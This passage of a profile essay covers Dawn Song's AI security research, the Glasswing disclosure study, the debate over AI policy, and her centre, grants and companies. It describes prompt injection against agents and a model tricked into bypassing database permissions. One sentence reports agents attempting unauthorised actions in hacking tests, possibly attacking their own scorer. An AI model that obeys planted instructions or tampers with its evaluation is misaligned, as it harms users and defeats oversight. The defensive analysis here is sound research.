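Song's group thought the advantage could eventually shift to defenders, because developers might get the best models before attackers do, and steadily fixing flaws would leave fewer to find.

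### What happened in 2026

Anthropic tried the first of these ideas with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work. IBM joined in May. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the excluded firms. They also took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them, so the extra discoveries did not overwhelm their staff.

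The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed far more vulnerabilities.

Mosk interprets the pattern as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. The pattern also fits a less hopeful possibility that Song's group raised, that defenders remove many flaws attackers would not have found. The study is evidence against the fear that publishing so many flaws would give attackers new targets and lead to a wave of attacks on these firms.

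The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the share stays steady. If developers worldwide disclose 100,000 flaws in a year instead of 50,000, and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400.

Disclosures also lag behind discoveries. Mosk notes that Anthropic reported its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The study counts only disclosed flaws, so it cannot show how quickly companies are repairing the rest.

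A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and Mosk had no data on when they do. The evidence so far therefore supports a narrower version of Song's argument. Large companies with early access to a better model have disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to fix the ones reported to them. Their results are little guide to how well protected a hospital is if it takes more than a year to update their software, or to what will happen once attackers have equally good models.

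### Agents as targets

AI agents can also be attacked. Song's group treats them as hybrid systems that combine a language model with ordinary software, such as a database or a web browser. An attacker can use either part to reach the other.

In one direction, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. In the other, the attacker uses the model to reach the software. Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's database by writing and running code. An attacker who is not allowed to see certain records could ask a question that leads the model to write code that gets around the access rules. This could work even if the database has no flaw of its own, because it accepts code written by a model that takes requests from strangers.

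Most defences are meant to make the model refuse bad instructions or to filter what goes in and out. Because such defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, Song's group also recommended limiting the damage a deceived model can do. Following old principles of computer security, developers can restrict which tools an agent may use, separate its parts from one another and monitor both the model and the software around it. In the database example, the agent would run each query with only the permissions of the person who asked, so that even a fully deceived model could not retrieve forbidden records.

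Proving that a whole agent is secure is much harder, because a proof requires an exact statement of what the system must never do. A programmer can specify that no message may overwrite neighbouring memory, but nobody has defined a harmful answer or a misunderstood request as exactly. The group suggested using separate methods for the model and the conventional software, and regarded the overall problem as unsolved.

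### Secure code and early access for defenders

For ordinary software, Song argued that building programs to be secure from the start will be more effective than finding and patching their flaws. AI would write a program together with a formal proof that it has certain security properties, and a computer would check the proof. This approach combines two of her older interests, program analysis and program synthesis. It also addresses the imbalance, because a proof that covers every possible input means an attacker can't find one that violates those properties.

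The main obstacle has been the labour that proofs require. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took tens of person-years, and programmers have to revise such proofs whenever the software changes. AI could do much of that work. Someone would still need to choose the right properties to prove, because a program can satisfy its proof and still be insecure in a way nobody thought to rule out. AI also would not soon help with the old software that hospitals and other slow-moving organisations already run.

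In the meantime, Song's group wanted developers to test new models for hacking ability before release and to publish detailed results. It suggested giving established defenders access to powerful models before likely attackers, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to decide who qualifies. It also wanted developers to assess the risks carefully before releasing a model's weights, the internal parameters that let anyone run it. Song also called for continuous public monitoring of AI's hacking abilities, and Berkeley researchers have launched an observatory to do this.

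Project Glasswing, an example of early access, did not give the model to independent researchers who search for flaws in return for bounties. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift may have helped users of software that the model had not reached. But companies in China and Russia had no access at all, and many people elsewhere use their products.

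### How much evidence should policy require?

On policy more broadly, Song is concerned about extreme risks and insists on evidence. She signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no particular law.

In 2024 Song and other academics wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that researchers disagreed too much about AI's risks for governments to choose good rules, and that policy should help settle the disagreements. They called for more research on risks, more openness from developers, better ways to detect harm after release, and stronger defences. They also wanted governments to decide in advance how to respond if certain capabilities or harms appeared.

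A 2025 article in *Science* by many of the same people, including Song, made the programme more concrete. Its recommendations included encouraging companies to evaluate models before release, requiring large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms once models are in use, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell objected to this general approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They warned that a high standard of proof can delay necessary rules, as it did when tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research before regulation. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, so governments that wait for proof may depend on information the companies have little reason to produce. They proposed that governments start with rules that reveal evidence, such as requirements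 to document models, report incidents and allow independent audits.

Both sides want governments to require more disclosure before the risks are well understood, so they are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ more in emphasis, over how much harm a government should have to show before it restricts what companies may build or release. To reduce delay, the 2024 proposal recommends agreeing on responses in advance so that governments can act as soon as the evidence arrives.

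The plan could work well for hacking, because benchmarks such as *CyberGym* give repeated measurements and a government could require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain score. It is less convincing for extinction risk, because conclusive evidence might come too late. There, the plan depends on finding earlier warning signs that people who disagree about the danger would still accept as a reason to act.

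## Where was the AI work done, and who paid for it?

Song has done most of her AI research as a professor at Berkeley, while co-directing a campus research centre and helping found two companies. Two directed grants for this research totalled $3.72 million, more than seven times the MacArthur award. For a few months in 2026, she also held a senior research post at Meta.

### From blockchain to AI agents

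At Berkeley, Song directs the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) with Christine Parlour, a finance scholar whose interests include decentralised finance, which uses blockchains to let people lend and trade without a bank. In *Summit on Decentralization & AI*, a 2025 presentation for possible sponsors, the centre said it had 18 faculty members and that its mission was to advance decentralised technology, make it "universally accessible" and support a "responsible digital economy".

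RDI was already running by December 2022, when the podcast host Jon Krohn released an interview with Song about its subject. In the interview, *Responsible Decentralized Intelligence* (Krohn, 2022), she explained how machine learning relates to blockchains and to several methods of protecting private data. None of these technologies requires one organisation to hold all the data or control the whole system. With a blockchain, many computers keep copies of the same record and agree on each new entry.

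Federated learning applies the idea to training a model. Suppose two hospitals want to train one together but cannot share their patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the copy's parameters to a coordinator, who averages them. If the hospitals have *n*₁ and *n*₂ records, and a given parameter has the values *w*₁ and *w*₂ in their copies, its value in the shared model is:

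*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

If one hospital has 1,000 records and a value of 0.2, and the other has 3,000 records and a value of 0.6, the shared value is 0.5. The hospitals then repeat the process from the shared model until it stops improving. The records never leave the hospitals, but the parameters can still reveal whatever the model has memorised. Differential privacy reduces that risk, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, can let the coordinator compute the average without seeing either hospital's parameters. Song's 2000 paper on encrypted email had the similar aim of getting useful work out of a server without trusting it.

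The word "responsible" has a looser meaning. Krohn listed a "Responsible Data Economy" among the topics of the interview, along with tools for training models without exposing private data. In its mission statement, RDI applies the word to the whole digital economy, which could cover a wide range of projects.

RDI expanded its work on AI while continuing its older work on blockchains. Its first two summits on decentralisation and AI drew more than 1,000 people to Berkeley in 2023 and more than 500 to New York in 2024. The third, in August 2025, was about how to build AI that is decentralised and open source at every level. RDI hosted an academic conference on blockchains over the next three days.

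By then, the centre's events on AI agents were larger. More than 2,000 people attended the 2025 summit in person and 40,000 online, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit* page. In August 2026, about 5,000 people came to the next one and about 100,000 watched online, according to the centre's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Safety was only one of the five themes the newsletter highlighted. The others included AI that improves itself and the infrastructure that agents need.

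At the 2026 summit, Song called coding and hacking abilities "two sides of the same coin" and said that developers cannot improve one without the other. If she is right, a company that improves its model's coding will also make it better at hacking, even if hacking isn't one of the company's goals. To limit the risk, the company would have to give up progress in coding or control who can use the model and for what.

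RDI also opened a standalone online course on AI agents on September 15, 2025, with lectures on how language models reason and plan and on uses such as writing code and controlling robots. The course was part of a series whose community had more than 25,000 learners just before the start, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025), and about 40,000 by January 2026. These numbers measure the series' reach better than its teaching, because they do not show how many people finished a course.

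The learners were natural entrants for a competition called AgentX–AgentBeats. Berkeley RDI argued in *Announcing* that existing tests of agents were fragmented and hard to reproduce, so the centre asked entrants to build or improve tests in the first phase and agents that did well on them in the second. More than 1,300 teams had joined by early January 2026, according to that month's newsletter, and the prizes, cloud credits and other resources were worth over $1 million. One track, run with the cloud computing company Lambda, set attacking agents against defending ones.

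Two projects from late 2025 dealt with hacking directly. The first was a workshop on November 6 and 12. According to the programme, researchers would assess the threats from AI, forecast new ones and look for ways to work together on defence. The speakers on the first day included winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems find and repair flaws in software. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also spoke, as did Song and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy.

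The second project was the Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory. In her November 2025 talk, Song said that she and her colleagues had recently launched it as an open platform where researchers could monitor AI's hacking abilities continuously. A paper can report scores only for the models available at the time of testing. Scores on *CyberGym* rose so quickly that a government relying on the original paper would soon have had outdated information.

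In the summer of 2026, after news reports that agents had attempted unauthorised actions during hacking tests, Song said that the testing system itself becomes "part of the attack surface", the set of things an attacker can target. An agent with hacking tools might, for example, attack the computer that records its score. An observatory therefore has to secure its tests as well as keep them current.

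Sponsors help pay for RDI's events. The 2025 presentation offered them meeting space, publicity and a private reception with speakers. The Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation co-hosted the 2026 summit, and the summit's sponsors included the PyTorch Foundation, which supports widely used machine learning tools. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *AgenticAI Summit 2026* notice, its chief technology officer would lead a workshop there.

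Google DeepMind also demonstrated its Gemini models to competition entrants, and Sierra, which sells AI agents, had a track for its own test. Working with companies gives RDI access to expensive computing and to people who know the newest systems, but it also means RDI has close ties to companies whose products it may evaluate. There is no sign that these ties have affected any published result, but they are a reason to value tests that outsiders can repeat.

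### Grants for stated projects

In February 2021, Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a grant of $330,000 over three years to UC Berkeley for Song's research on adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working when someone is trying to make it fail. Open Philanthropy described the research as a way to improve AI safety. Song's group had been publishing on attacks against neural networks since 2016, so the grant did not start this work.

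A much larger grant followed in June 2025. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3.39 million over three years for a test of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, in a project led by Song. Open Philanthropy recommended this grant too, after a public request for proposals on better ways to measure what AI models can do.

The benchmark is supposed to cover the full "kill chain", the series of steps from studying a target and breaking in to stealing data or doing damage. Testing the steps separately can give a misleading impression of the danger. If an attack has five steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each in a single attempt, its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A better model that completes each step 95% of the time more than doubles that chance, to about 77%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker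 can often retry a failed one, so testing the whole attack directly is more informative than multiplying the chances for each step.

The grant probably did not pay for the original *CyberGym*. Song's group released that benchmark in the same month as the award, so most of the work must have come earlier. The grant and the benchmark also differ in purpose, since *CyberGym* mainly tests one part of an attack.

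The follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E*, came out a year later. Its title and the grant's stated purpose both include "end-to-end", but the benchmark follows a flaw from discovery to repair, while the grant is for following an attack from beginning to end. In their acknowledgements, Shi and colleagues credited the UC Noyce Initiative, a University of California research programme, with part of the support and did not mention Good Ventures. The grant may have helped Song's group in other ways, but there is no direct evidence that it paid for either benchmark.

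Paying for tests of attacks could help attackers. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the abilities their benchmark measures could make attacks easier if people misused them, and they included repair partly to encourage better defence. The concern is greater for a benchmark that covers only attacks. Developers can use an automatic test to train a model as well as to measure it, so it could help someone build a model that is better at attacks. The case for the grant is that companies and governments need to know what models can do before criminals find out, and Song's group had called for such testing before release.

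Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has supported two other projects. One is about the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Agents that behave well separately may cause harm together. For example, pricing agents for two competing shops might each learn that it earns more when neither cuts its price, and customers would pay more even though nobody told the agents to collude. Schmidt Sciences lists three methods for the project: game theory, which studies how each party's best choice depends on what the others do; simulations of many agents; and representation engineering, which examines and alters a model's internal representations. The philanthropy first listed the project under its AI Safety Science programme, which it later renamed Science of Trustworthy AI.

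The other project is to develop AI tools that write software together with a proof of its security, an approach Song prefers to patching. Her 2025 senior fellowship from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, supports this work. AI2050 describes the aim as eliminating "entire classes of vulnerabilities" before anyone uses the software. The MacArthur citation has similar wording, although the research it honoured in 2010 was about blocking attacks on software already in use.

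The table compares these awards with the MacArthur Fellowship. Schmidt Sciences' descriptions of its two awards do not state an amount or a length.

| Award | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Fellowship | September 2010 | $500,000 | 5 years | Anything Song chose |
| Open Philanthropy grant | February 2021 | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| Good Ventures grant | June 2025 | $3,390,000 | 3 years | A benchmark for AI cyberattacks |
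| Schmidt Sciences project | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Safety in systems of many agents |
| AI2050 senior fellowship | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | AI-written code with proofs of security |

The MacArthur Fellowship paid Song herself $100,000 a year. The 2021 grant provided $110,000 a year, and the 2025 grant provided $1.13 million a year. The sums are not quite comparable, because both grants went to the university to fund a whole group's research.

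The MacArthur Foundation chose Song and let her decide what to work on, whereas Open Philanthropy, for its 2025 grant, first chose a subject, measuring AI's abilities, and then looked for people to work on it. The AI2050 award is called a fellowship, but it comes with a project description, so it more closely resembles the directed grants.

### Two companies and a short stay at Meta

Song also took her research into business, co-founding Oasis Labs in 2018 to protect private data with blockchain technology. The company's work was in the same area as RDI's early events, and Krohn introduced her in 2022 as founder of Oasis Labs and co-director of RDI.

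Virtue AI, which she founded with three other researchers in 2024, was closer to her work on attacks against AI. Its platform tested customers' AI systems, protected them while they ran and checked that they complied with rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*, the tests looked for weaknesses using more than 100 of the company's own attack algorithms. Investors funded the company in at least two rounds, and its law firm, Cooley (2026), advised it on them.

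In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Song and two of her co-founders, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI division, with other members of the team. Axios had seen an internal memo that presented the hiring as a way to keep Meta's products and increasingly capable agents safe. Song, whose title was Vice President of AI Research, and Li were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research laboratory.

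Meta did not buy Virtue AI. Cooley, which represented the company in the deal, called it an "acqui-hire", in which one company takes on another's staff without necessarily buying its business. On August 17, the security company Fortinet announced that it had acquired Virtue AI (RTTNews, 2026, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI For Undisclosed Terms*). The founders and their technology thus went to different companies within two months. Fortinet did not disclose the price but called it immaterial to its business (Tarre, 2026, *Fortinet buys Virtue AI to bolster AI security tools*). A sum that is immaterial to a company of Fortinet's size could still be large for the sellers.

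On October 2, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up, a group that presumably included Song. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety.

Stone's explanation gives only Meta's side, and "work styles" could mean anything from office routine to a disagreement about how to do safety research. Song does not appear to have commented publicly on the departure, so there is no good evidence either way on whether a dispute over safety was the reason for it.

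Song kept her Berkeley posts while at Meta. RDI's August 12 newsletter listed her as a professor, co-director of the centre and a Meta vice president. Jeon (2026), reporting on the departures for the Korean outlet iNews24 on October 3, described her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of RDI, which appear to be her current positions.
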